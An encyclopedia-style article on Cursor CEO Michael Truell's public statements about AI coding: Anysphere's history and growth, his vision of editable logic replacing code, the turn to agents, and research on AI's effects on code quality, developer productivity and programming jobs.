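# Michael Truell's public statements on AI and software as chief executive of Anysphere

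## Michael Truell, Anysphere and the record of what he has said

Michael Truell is an American software engineer and the chief executive of Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, an AI tool for writing software. He founded Anysphere in 2022 with Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, fellow students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Elon Musk's SpaceX has owned Anysphere since August 2026, and Cursor has been called Grok Build since November 30, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

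In interviews and essays, mostly from 2024 and 2025, Truell argued mainly that people will stop writing code and instead describe how they want software to work and look. He also discussed how long the change would take, what it would mean for professional programmers, whom he wanted to hire and why Anysphere should stay independent. Millions of programmers used his product by the end of 2025, so few people were better placed to watch them take up AI, though he also had a commercial interest in their doing so.

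### From Halite to Cursor

Truell grew up in New York City and started coding at 11 to make his own mobile games, he told Garfinkle (2026) in *Cursor's crossroads*. At 15 he and a partner built Halite, a game in which players write programs that fight for territory on a grid. According to Goel and Rollet (2026) in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, the game attracted thousands of users, most of them students who had never coded, and won a $10,000 prize from a mathematics association.

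Truell studied computer science and mathematics at MIT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Cursor's 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* that he spent the summer after his first year as an intern at Google, working on language models for ranking feeds. That summer he also met Ali Partovi, an investor who looks for gifted student programmers. Partovi gave him a written coding test meant to take about an hour, and Truell finished it in less than ten minutes. Partovi later became one of Anysphere's first investors. Reporters disagree on whether Truell completed his degree. Goel and Rollet write that he founded the company after graduating, but Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that he dropped out.

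Truell has told the story of Cursor's origin many times, in much the same way. Around 2020, OpenAI and others published papers on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. Truell explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team* that he took this to mean AI would get much better even if nobody had another good idea. In 2021 the founders tried an early version of GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product that suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. It was the first AI product they had found really useful. They had been considering academic careers, but trying Copilot led them to build things instead, he told Newton in *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*.

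The founders used this to work out a formula for a company. They would pick one area of knowledge work and build the best program for it. Once many people used the program, the company could see where the AI helped and where people had to correct it, and use that information to improve both the product and its underlying models.

They applied the formula first to mechanical engineering, with tools for computer-aided design. Programming interested them more, but they assumed that other companies were already working on it, while mechanical engineering looked "sleepy and uncompetitive". The choice went badly because none of the four was a mechanical engineer, and they concluded that they would have to train their own models from the start, when the internet held little data on three-dimensional parts. Truell put this detour at four months in Lenny's Podcast's *Michael Truell*, at "six or so"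 with Newton, and at six to seven in an interview quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Michael Truell*. Another interview in Buteau's collection refers to "a year wandering in the desert", which probably includes the other false starts. Two of the founders spent time on encrypted messaging, and the group also tinkered with narrow tools for financial analysts and for checking code.

Truell usually says the founders came back to programming because the companies already there lacked ambition. Asif was more concrete on Fridman's podcast, saying that the models kept getting better while Copilot stayed the same. Other accounts add that the founders got early access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in late 2022, and that the jump in ability convinced them all programming would eventually pass through such models. In June 2025 Truell also admitted to an audience at Y Combinator, a startup accelerator,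 that the team's first ideas had failed and that they were desperate. These accounts are compatible, but the one Truell usually gives flatters Cursor most.

Truell said in a keynote that the first version of Cursor took about two weeks to put together, according to *Cursor's 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline* (Lake, 2026). The first two users disliked it. Anysphere released Cursor in March 2023 and then spent roughly a year improving it before growth accelerated.

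### What Cursor does

A code editor, or integrated development environment (IDE), is the application in which programmers write, search, run and correct code. Truell compares it to a souped-up word processor. The editor colors parts of the code to make them easier to scan, links each name to its definition and catches simple errors. Anysphere built Cursor on a modified copy of VS Code, Microsoft's free editor. A plug-in would have been less work, but it could have changed only what VS Code allows, and the founders expected programming as a whole to change.

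Basic autocomplete suggests how to finish the line the programmer is typing. Cursor's version, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change and where it will fall. If one edit makes a second one necessary eighteen lines further down, Tab jumps there and proposes it, and the programmer accepts with one key. Asif reasoned that once someone's intention is clear, the remaining keystrokes add no information, so the software may as well supply them. Sanger explained that because the suggestions have to arrive almost instantly, Anysphere trained small models that take in a great deal of the surrounding code and produce very little text. By August 2025, according to Truell, Tab was making more than a billion model calls a day.

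For bigger requests, Cursor relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Anysphere paid to use them and combined them with its own models, which the founders had expected to wait a long time before training. Since 2025 the company has also developed Composer, a family of coding models whose later versions are built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Depending on outside models had become uncomfortable by then because Anthropic had started selling a rival product, Claude Code. Garfinkle describes Cursor as paying retail prices for models that Anthropic gets wholesale.

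Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that takes an instruction and searches, edits and runs code over many steps by itself. Cursor has had agents since 2024, though programmers knew it mainly as an editor. In March 2026 Anysphere's president, Oskar Schulz, told Garfinkle that 95% of Cursor's users were agent users and that the editor was no longer the right form for the product. The date of Truell's statements matters because in 2024 he was explaining a better editor, while by 2026 he was explaining how to manage many agents.

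### Growth

Anysphere's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $100 million in January 2025, $500 million in May and $1 billion in October. It passed $2 billion in February 2026, according to two unnamed investors cited by Garfinkle, and Goel and Rollet cite a report of $4 billion by June. Investors valued the company at $2.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $29.3 billion that November, and SpaceX paid $60 billion for it. This revenue did not necessarily mean profit, and one of the company's own backers told Garfinkle that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business."

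### The statements in date order

Truell was slow to become a public figure. When he appeared on Lenny's Podcast, the host, Lenny Rachitsky, introduced it as only his second podcast. The main items are these:

- **Autumn 2023 and August 2024.** Two company essays announced new funding. Cursor's *We Raised $8M from OpenAI* described a tool that might write most of the world's software "in a few years". In Cursor's *Series A and Magic* the aim had grown to all the world's software, and the date had softened to "one day".
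- **October 2024.** All four founders talked to Lex Fridman about how Cursor works, why they built an editor and how models improve.
- **May 2025.** On Lenny's Podcast Truell covered what comes after code, the value of taste, competition and hiring.
- **June 2025.** Y Combinator's interview, *Cursor CEO* (2025), came out on June 11 and returned to taste and the future beyond code. His remarks on the failed first ideas date from the same month, at the accelerator's AI Startup School.
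- **August 2025.** Newton, as guest host of The Verge's podcast Decoder, asked him about productivity, amateur programmers and the speed of change.
- **December 2025.** At the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference he contrasted Cursor with vibe coding, which means generating software without reading or understanding the code, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also said that an AI help desk handled 80% of his employees' support tickets, according to Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*.
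- **February 2026.** In Collison and Truell (2026), *Patrick Collison on Stripe's Early Choices, Smalltalk, and What Comes After Coding*, he was the interviewer, on Cursor's own podcast.
- **March 2026.** He discussed Claude Code and the company's independence with Garfinkle.
- **2026, company essays.** One divided AI coding into three eras: autocomplete, agents that answer prompts, and agents that work alone in the cloud, in the summary by daily.dev. Another, by Truell and Asif, *Meet the new Cursor*, introduced a version of Cursor for directing many agents.
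- **June 2026.** His keynote at Cursor's Compile conference presented agents as colleagues who could take on whole projects. On the sale, he said that the two firms had "lots to do together", in the report by Combs (2026), *Cursor CEO 'excited to join forces' with SpaceX after acquisition*.

The latest of these dated statements come from before the sale closed in August 2026.

### How far to trust them

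Truell was predicting a future in which his own product was central, often to friendly interviewers. In a16z's *Michael Truell*, he was interviewed by Martin Casado, who sat on Anysphere's board and represented Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had invested in the company. Collison had also invested. *The rise of Cursor*, from Lenny's Newsletter, carries a notice that Rachitsky may own stakes in the companies discussed. These ties don't make Truell's answers false, but they make the interviews in which someone challenged him more valuable. Newton asked why anyone should choose Cursor over Claude Code, and Garfinkle confronted him with the talk that Cursor was finished.

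Truell's comments about Anthropic could depend heavily on the setting. In *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, an undated 2026 interview on the website of Anthropic, his supplier, he praised the company as principled and as a platform on which others could build lasting businesses. Yet Goel and Rollet report that on January 5 of that year he had called an emergency meeting and told staff that Cursor needed its own model. He may have meant both, but anyone who read only the interview would come away with a poor idea of how he saw the market.

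The report of the meeting also has weaknesses. Goel and Rollet do not name the employees they relied on, and Cursor declined to comment. The article also gets the chronology wrong: it places Composer's appearance after the meeting, but Anysphere had begun work on it the year before. Two employees agreed on the message, so the gist is probably right, but the exact words are not safe to quote as Truell's.

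Even basic company figures vary. Truell told Anthropic that Cursor had 700 employees and served over 60% of the Fortune 500. In June 2026, Lake put the figures at more than 300 employees and 67%. The lower headcount may be an old number that reporters kept reusing.

Some of the best-known lines were published under the team's name. *Series A and Magic*, signed "Anysphere Team", promised a magical tool that would write all the world's software. Maginative's *Anysphere Raises $60M For AI-Powered Coding Tool, Cursor* then printed nearly the same sentence as a quotation from Truell. He presumably agreed with it, but it is weak evidence of how he would put the point himself, and he has been more careful in conversation. Similarly, Asif, Sanger and Lunnemark made many of the technical claims in the Fridman interview that readers might credit to Truell.

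Uncertainty about the exact wording of the interviews is a smaller problem. A human transcriber produced Fridman's transcript, which names each speaker but carries a warning about errors. Buteau's quotations come from automatic captions. A transcript of Lenny's Podcast has "Code Pilot" instead of Copilot. In a transcript of the Decoder interview, Truell hopes that people will only need to "testify" their minimal intent, where he surely said "specify".

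## What he expects to replace code, and why he wants people in control

Truell gave his fullest account of what comes after code on Lenny's Podcast in May 2025. He began by rejecting two popular predictions. One is that programming will stay much as it is, with people editing text in formal languages such as TypeScript, Go or Rust. He disagrees because he expects AI to get much better. The other is that people will ask a chatbot for an app and then for changes to it, as if they were messaging an engineering department. He objected that this "lacks a lot of precision". Someone who wants full control over how software looks and works needs a more exact way to show what should change.

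He expects something "weirder than both", a written form of a program's logic that is far shorter than code and reads more like English. It might resemble pseudocode, the informal outline that programmers write to explain a procedure to each other. People could read it, point at a part and edit it without dealing with millions of lines of code. He thought the change would be gradual and start with professional engineers.

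Truell had suggested the idea in more detail, and with more doubt, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in October 2024. A programmer could edit a program as pseudocode and have the software make matching changes to the real code, or work on the code directly. He called this "a fuzzy idea" and said time would tell whether it worked. He was surer of the principles behind it, which were speed, control and keeping the programmer "in the driver's seat". He said the best engineering involves many "tiny micro decisions" about what to build, and hard trade-offs such as speed against cost, whereas people outside engineering imagine that engineers merely carry out a complete specification. In his view, anyone who delegates through a text box gives those decisions away. His co-founder Arvid Lunnemark added that speed matters because people often don't know what they want until they have seen a first version.

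Truell told Rachitsky that he wanted people in control partly because AI could not yet do everything, and partly because the founders cared about human control "for personal reasons". Better models weaken only the first reason.

### A refund rule in three forms

An invented example shows what he means by precision. Suppose a shop owner wants the shop's website to handle refunds. The owner might type this into a chat box: "Let customers return things within 30 days for a refund." An AI might then write these lines of code:

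```
def refund(order, item, today):
    if (today - order.delivered_on).days > 30:
        return 0
    if item.final_sale:
        return 0
    return item.price_paid
```

An editable statement of the same logic might look like this:

- Customers can claim a refund up to 30 days after delivery.
- Final-sale items get no refund.
- Refund the price the customer paid for the item, after discounts.
- Do not refund shipping.

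The chat request left at least four decisions to the AI: whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery, whether sale items qualify, whether the customer gets back the full or the discounted price, and who pays for shipping. The code settles all four, though it settles shipping only by leaving it out. An owner who can't read code would probably learn the answers when a customer complained. The owner can see each decision in the written statement, and could change "delivery" to "purchase" and have the software update the code.

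The owner could put all of this into the chat message, but a chat is a record of requests, and after fifty of them nobody can easily tell from it what the program does. Truell's version would show the current rules, but it would be hard to keep both short and complete. Once it covered damaged goods, gift cards and payments that fail halfway, it would approach the length of the code.

On Fridman's podcast, Lunnemark predicted that programmers would review formal specifications while an AI proved that the code met them. Truell replied that people care about things that a specification language won't easily capture.

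### Taste and logic design

If people no longer write code, they need different skills. Truell told Rachitsky that "taste" would become more valuable. He meant taste in the logic of software as well as in the colors and smooth animations that most people associate with the word. Designers already have good tools for specifying how software looks, he said, but the best way to represent how it works is still code. He therefore expected an engineer to become more like "a logic designer", concentrating more on what the software should do and less on how it does it. He defined taste as "having the right idea for what should be built" and conceded that the word might be "a little bit of a misnomer". In the refund example, taste would include judging that it is fairer to count from delivery.

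He also predicted a shift from carefulness to taste, with engineers spending less effort guarding against mistakes. He said the industry was "very far from this right now" and that carefulness was still an extremely important skill. He had said on Fridman's podcast that this shift would require AI to check code as well as generate it, or the problems of programming with AI would become "untenable".

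### Small steps and shaky foundations

In 2025, Truell said that the customers who did best with AI usually worked in small steps, specifying a little, reviewing a little and repeating. This takes about the same total effort as writing one long instruction, letting the AI work and reviewing everything at the end, but he said that one giant instruction was "a little bit of a recipe for disaster right now". He also told people to try ambitious requests on side projects, where failure does little harm, to learn what the models could do. He thought junior engineers tended to rely on AI too much and senior engineers tended to underrate it.

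He used vibe coding as an example of what happens when nobody reviews the work. He told Rachitsky that people who don't understand the details soon create something too big for them to change, full of decisions that the AI made for them. That December, he compared vibe coding to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing about the wiring or what is under the floorboards, according to *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He said that as the builder adds more floors, "things start to kind of crumble".

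He was objecting to people who never look at the code, not to delegation in general. In the same talk he said that people could increasingly ask an AI to do "end-to-end tasks", and that Cursor let them step back where they wanted to.

### The case for handing over whole tasks

Some people who build coding agents think programmers should step back much further. In Sacra's *Zach Lloyd, CEO of Warp, on the 3 phases of AI coding*, Lloyd, whose company competes with Cursor, described a progression from autocomplete to interactive agents and then to more automated development. With an interactive agent, "you prompt an agent to do the bulk of the coding" and supply the context it needs, rather than opening an editor, finding the files and typing. He acknowledged that most professionals had not fully adopted this way of working. By March 2026 he was blunter, telling Garfinkle that "'The IDE is dead'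 is real".

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, argued from experience, telling Garfinkle, "We invented agentic coding as a thing," and adding that it had proved useful first to Anthropic and then to its customers. Cursor had agents in 2024 and Claude Code came out in February 2025, so it is doubtful that Anthropic invented agentic coding. His claim that it is useful is more plausible, since Claude Code had more than 300,000 business customers by early 2026.

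There are further arguments for delegation beyond these remarks. Someone who hands over whole tasks can run several at once instead of reviewing every small step of one. An agent can also search the existing code, run the program and fix some of its own errors before anyone looks at the work. If a request is imprecise, a model could ask about anything unclear, or produce several versions and let the person choose, as Aman Sanger, another Cursor co-founder, suggested on Fridman's podcast. The shop's agent could ask about shipping and take the other rules from the terms already on the website. If most small decisions have an obvious answer, people lose little by leaving them to the agent.

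Truell accepted part of this. He told Rachitsky that agents working in the background suited tasks where it is easy to say what you want and what counts as correct, such as fixing bugs. But he said such tasks were "definitely not all of programming". Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks fit that description.

### Cursor's turn to agents

Cursor's users moved quickly toward delegating work to agents. In March 2025, the product had about 2.5 users of Tab, its autocomplete, for every agent user. In his early 2026 essay *The third era of AI software development*, Truell reported that agent users now outnumbered Tab users two to one. According to daily.dev's summary, agents working alone on cloud computers also created 35% of Anysphere's own pull requests (proposed changes that a team can review before adding them to the shared code).

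The 95% figure from Anysphere's president, Oskar Schulz, fits that ratio if about half of all users also still used Tab. He told Garfinkle that the reason for moving past the editor was that people can now "produce 10 times more code". Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era* treated the shift as confirming a view already common in Silicon Valley. Bonifacic reported that when SpaceX renamed the product in November, it kept Cursor's agent harness, the software around a model that lets it search files, edit them and run commands.

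Truell's descriptions changed as well. In his 2026 interview with Anthropic, he said that using Cursor was like "asking a bunch of helpers" to build parts of your software. He was excited about agents that could work productively for hours or days, and about "software factories" that improve a company's software "on autopilot". He said programming used to be hard because computers "couldn't fill in the gaps", but a year earlier he had worried about an AI filling them with decisions that people could not control. His new description is close to the idea he had rejected, that building software would be like chatting with an engineering department, although he had always expected people to hand over some tasks.

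In the essay, developers still exercise control, but as directors who define problems, run several agents and review the results. Truell told Anthropic that an agent could return with a video of what it had run and tested. The video is quick to check, but it covers only the cases the agent tried. If it shows a successful refund on day 12, the shop owner still doesn't know whether the software handles a request on day 31 correctly.

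As of December 2026, no widely used coding product appears to offer the editable layer of logic that Truell expects, a readable description of a whole program that people edit in place of its code. Agents often draft plans that people can edit, but a plan describes a job to do, and the code remains the only full record of how the program behaves. The 2026 version of Cursor has a Design Mode, which lets developers point at part of a web page instead of describing it in words. Truell wanted this kind of pointing, but Design Mode provides it for the look of software, where he thought good tools already existed.

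The nearest thing in common use is the files of written instructions for agents that teams save alongside their code, which set out coding standards, project background and rules for the AI. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied such files in 441 company code repositories and found that teams never changed 73.8% of them after adding them. Truell imagined a document that people would work in every day. The existing files mostly cover how an AI should work, and they do not set out the program's logic.

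### What happened to the code

The best-known test of code quality after AI adoption concerns Cursor itself. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not visibly adopted it. The researchers identified the adopters by the configuration files that Cursor users save with their code. They then compared how each group changed over the same months, so that trends affecting both groups would cancel out.

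The amount of code added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Two signs of lower quality lasted longer. Automated checks for likely faults gave 30% more warnings, and complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 41%.

Much of the increase came from the projects getting bigger. After allowing for size and pace of work, He and colleagues found no significant effect on warnings and a 9% rise in complexity. They also estimated that when complexity doubles, a project later adds 64.5% less code. This fits Truell's warning that each new floor is harder to build. However, complexity would have had to triple to cancel the initial speed gain, so the researchers suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool.

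The study did not measure whether people read the AI's code, so it is not a direct test of vibe coding. Its results are still awkward for Truell, who presented Cursor as the better alternative. They may not apply to large companies, because half the projects had three contributors or fewer. The tools have also improved greatly since the study.

Three members of the team then studied agents that submit whole pull requests. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. The number of code changes rose by 36% in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool. Where people already used an AI editor, it rose by only 3%, which was not statistically significant. Some differences between the groups existed before adoption, which makes the estimates less certain.

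Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalyzed these projects to see whether written instructions made a difference. Where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in projects without instruction files and by 27% in projects with them. The researchers acknowledge that teams that write such files may simply be more disciplined, but the result is consistent with Truell's belief that people get better software when they state precisely what they want.

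In a controlled experiment for *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects, had AI agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed tests of the original behavior. Agents then had to make a further change to either the rewritten code or the human original. They did worse on the AI-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test set, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard complexity scores mostly failed to explain the gap. The clearest clues were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors, the kind of micro-decisions Truell had described. The models dated from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

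Other evidence is more favorable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Within 90 days, projects reversed 11.4% of the changes they had accepted from Cursor and 11.5% of those from people. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, another coding agent. Code from each of the five agents studied needed no more upkeep per line than human code.

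The findings can be reconciled, because Kraishan measured upkeep per line, and only for changes that projects had accepted, while He and colleagues measured whole projects as they grew. AI-written code may need no more upkeep per line and still leave a team with much more to understand. Kraishan concluded that human attention for review was becoming the scarce resource. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, likewise described verification as the growing bottleneck. Engineers still seem to need the carefulness that Truell expected to matter less, though now more for checking code than for writing it.

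## How long he expects automation to take, and what it means for programmers

Truell expected AI to transform programming, but slowly. On Lenny's Podcast in May 2025, he said that AI would matter more than any change in technology since the arrival of computers, including the internet, but that it would be "a multi-decade thing". He thought most people were too close to one of two extremes, believing either that it would all happen very fast or that it was all hype. He expected a "long messy middle" before anyone could step back and ask for finished software. In August he told Newton that "it's going to take decades". In November he said executives easily underestimate "how far away we are from the limit of automating software", according to Founderboat's *We are in a market that's had an iPod moment* (2025).

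A much earlier date came up on Lenny's Podcast, but it is safer to attribute it to Rachitsky than to Truell. Rachitsky summed up Truell's idea of editable pseudocode by saying that things would start to shift "in the next year essentially". Truell answered, "Yep. We think it ends up looking like that," and went on to talk about professional engineers and human control. He was agreeing about what the change would look like, and he neither repeated the date nor corrected it.

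Although he spoke of "decades", Truell seems to have expected AI to automate a large part of programming quickly and the rest to take a very long time. Newton reminded him of a recent prediction that within six to twelve months professional engineers might hand 20 or 25% of their job to AI to do from start to finish. Truell replied that in a year or so, "in the bull case", AI could probably do "over half of programming as it exists today" from written instructions.

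### The obstacles he named

He told Rachitsky that some of the obstacles were scientific. Models had to become faster, cheaper and smarter, handle more kinds of data and take actions in the real world. Other obstacles concerned the interface, because someone still had to work out what people should see and control.

He was more specific with Newton, saying that a model does not learn a company's code, or learn from its own mistakes, as a new employee would. Developers can give it a longer context window (the amount of text or images it can take in at once) or train it further on collected examples. Truell said both methods had big issues, and guessed that the field produces an idea good enough to replace them about once every three years. Models also had to see and click so that they could try out the software they had built and use monitoring tools designed for people. They had to stay coherent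 on tasks that would take a person weeks, when in 2025 they managed minutes or sometimes hours. He compared this to self-driving cars, which people in 2017 had expected within a year.

Agents have since made progress on the last two, as Cursor's test videos and longer-running agents show. Instruction files are only a workaround for the learning problem, because the agent has to reread its lessons for every task.

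### A faster forecast and a sceptical one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected much faster change. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

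Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who coined the term "vibe coding", was more sceptical. He argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that agents could not yet learn continually or handle enough kinds of data, two of the gaps on Truell's list. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. That same month, October 2025, he called the excitement about agents "exaggerated", according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), but by January he was describing a phase shift in programming. Even before he changed his mind, his estimate of a decade was shorter than Truell's "decades", though the two were not forecasting quite the same thing.

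Amodei predicted who would write the code, and little can be inferred from that about how much faster developers would work or how much AI would finish without them. The evidence on these three questions supports different conclusions.

### How much of the code AI writes

Amodei's forecast was roughly right for some of the companies that build the tools. Agents were writing 100% of Cursor's own code by March 2026, Garfinkle reported, and the company estimated that its customers used Cursor to write 150 million lines a day. AI's share was lower elsewhere. In February 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main site for storing code. That figure leaves out every other AI tool, so the total AI share was higher.

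Cursor's own data, as reported by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), show that the average developer's weekly output rose from about 3,600 lines of code in January 2025 to 8,600 in May 2026. A few people produced much of the AI-written code. The Gini coefficient was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means everyone produces the same amount and 1 means one person produces everything.

Even if AI wrote 100% of the code, programming would not be automated. In the earlier refund example, an agent could write every line while the shop owner still decided when the 30 days start and checked that the rule worked. Suppose a new feature takes four hours of writing code and six hours of deciding what it should do, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take six hours.

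Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found something similar in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. They compared developers who took up each kind of AI tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that extra AI output does little to make up for a shortage of human work. They also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces had grown moderately, but total app use had not grown.

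### How much faster developers work

Truell made a fairly modest claim about speed. He agreed with Newton that what used to take eight hours now took five or six, a saving of roughly 25 to 38%, but only in some companies.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the best-known test of such claims, a randomized trial by METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and each of the 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

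Becker and colleagues looked for reasons for the slowdown in surveys and screen recordings. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the slowdown was worse on tasks the developers knew well. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, so inexperience with it does not seem to explain the result. The researchers warned against generalizing and thought AI might help a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial fits Truell's view that programming in a big, old codebase is hard to speed up. It also means that Cursor's popularity with engineers is weak evidence that it saves them time.

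METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. This time, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, and that interval also included zero.

METR does not trust these numbers, because by then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the work where AI helped most. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early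 2026 than it had before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

Developers themselves reported far more. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question, perhaps because people use AI for quick jobs that matter less. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

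Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, found a better result for Cursor. He compared 24 organizations that had made its agent their default with eight similar ones that had not, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). Those using the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in the share they soon reversed. According to Plushcap's summary, developers were 6% more likely to accept the agent's code for each standard deviation of experience. Truell's remark that senior engineers underrated AI may no longer have applied to those using the agent.

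Sarkar's figure doesn't contradict the METR trial, because he counted output and the trial measured time. Teams can merge more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces or taking on jobs they would once have skipped. The organizations also chose whether to adopt the agent, and the comparison group of eight was small.

More output can also require more checking. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Some teams could plausibly save as much as Truell described, but none of these studies can confirm that a typical company would.

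### How much AI finishes without a person

Truell's prediction of 20 or 25% was for around the middle of 2026. Anysphere had arguably passed it by then, since agents were creating 35% of its pull requests early that year. However, a pull request can be tiny, and people still have to decide whether to accept it, so 35% of pull requests may be much less than 35% of an engineer's job. Anysphere also had more reason than most companies to use agents. His bull case of over half of all programming is harder to judge, because nobody measures programming in a way that would show whether he was right.

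In the study by Demirer and colleagues, autonomous agents took the total increase in commits from 140% to 180%, yet releases were still up by only 30%. The remaining human work included more than deciding what to build. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI isn't good at. Better models may be able to do those tasks fairly soon.

People were also giving AI harder work. Cursor and Sarkar studied 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, when much better models came out. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reported that complex requests to Cursor's AI rose by 68% and simple ones by 22%. Developers waited four to six weeks after a better model came out before trying it on more complex tasks. Requests about documentation, architecture and code review each grew by more than 50%, while requests about an app's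 appearance grew by 15%. Agents were doing more of the work around the code, but people were still requesting it one task at a time.

### Whether cheaper software means more engineers

Rachitsky asked whether companies would start to need fewer engineers. Truell thought they would need more, "long into the future", because people want far more software than anyone can afford to build. He said that in one of his first jobs, he made internal tools for a biotechnology company. The tools on the market were "horrible" and didn't fit the company's work, and its staff wanted many more than he had time to make. He said that even simple productivity software can cost as much as a blockbuster movie, so demand would grow a lot if costs fell. He also expected specialists to keep building most software. He told Newton that even if anyone could make software, about 5% of people would care enough to make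 what everyone else uses.

The argument depends on how much demand for software rises when it takes less labor to build. If AI cuts the labor in each piece of software by 40%, companies have to build two-thirds more software to keep the same number of engineers busy. Demirer and colleagues found that app use stayed flat, which is a bad sign for Truell's argument, but a biotechnology company's internal tools would never appear in an app marketplace. Melas-Kyriazi compared a 44% rise in messages per Cursor user to the Jevons effect, in which people use more of something because it has become more efficient. That rise is evidence of demand for AI, though, and companies could meet that demand without hiring anyone.

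*AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Crane and Soto (2026), found that the number of coders in the United States was still growing, though much more slowly than before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A slowdown in the industries that employ coders did not explain the change.

Young developers have done much worse than older ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Sivan quotes their finding that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. Employment of older developers stayed stable or grew, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that the gap for young workers in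 the occupations most exposed to AI had widened to 19%.

Critics responded quickly, according to Fortune (2026). Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* noted that researchers at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, had just used a similar method and reached a very different conclusion. casilli.fr's *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* argued that economists were looking for these workers in the wrong places. Others blamed the sharp rise in interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. They also conceded that the pattern weakens when they control for education, that some of it began before generative AI, and that it is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They called their results descriptive rather than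 causal.

If the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, it is also odd that weaker tools would have been replacing people in 2023. Employers may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or AI may have helped most with the simple tasks that juniors used to get.

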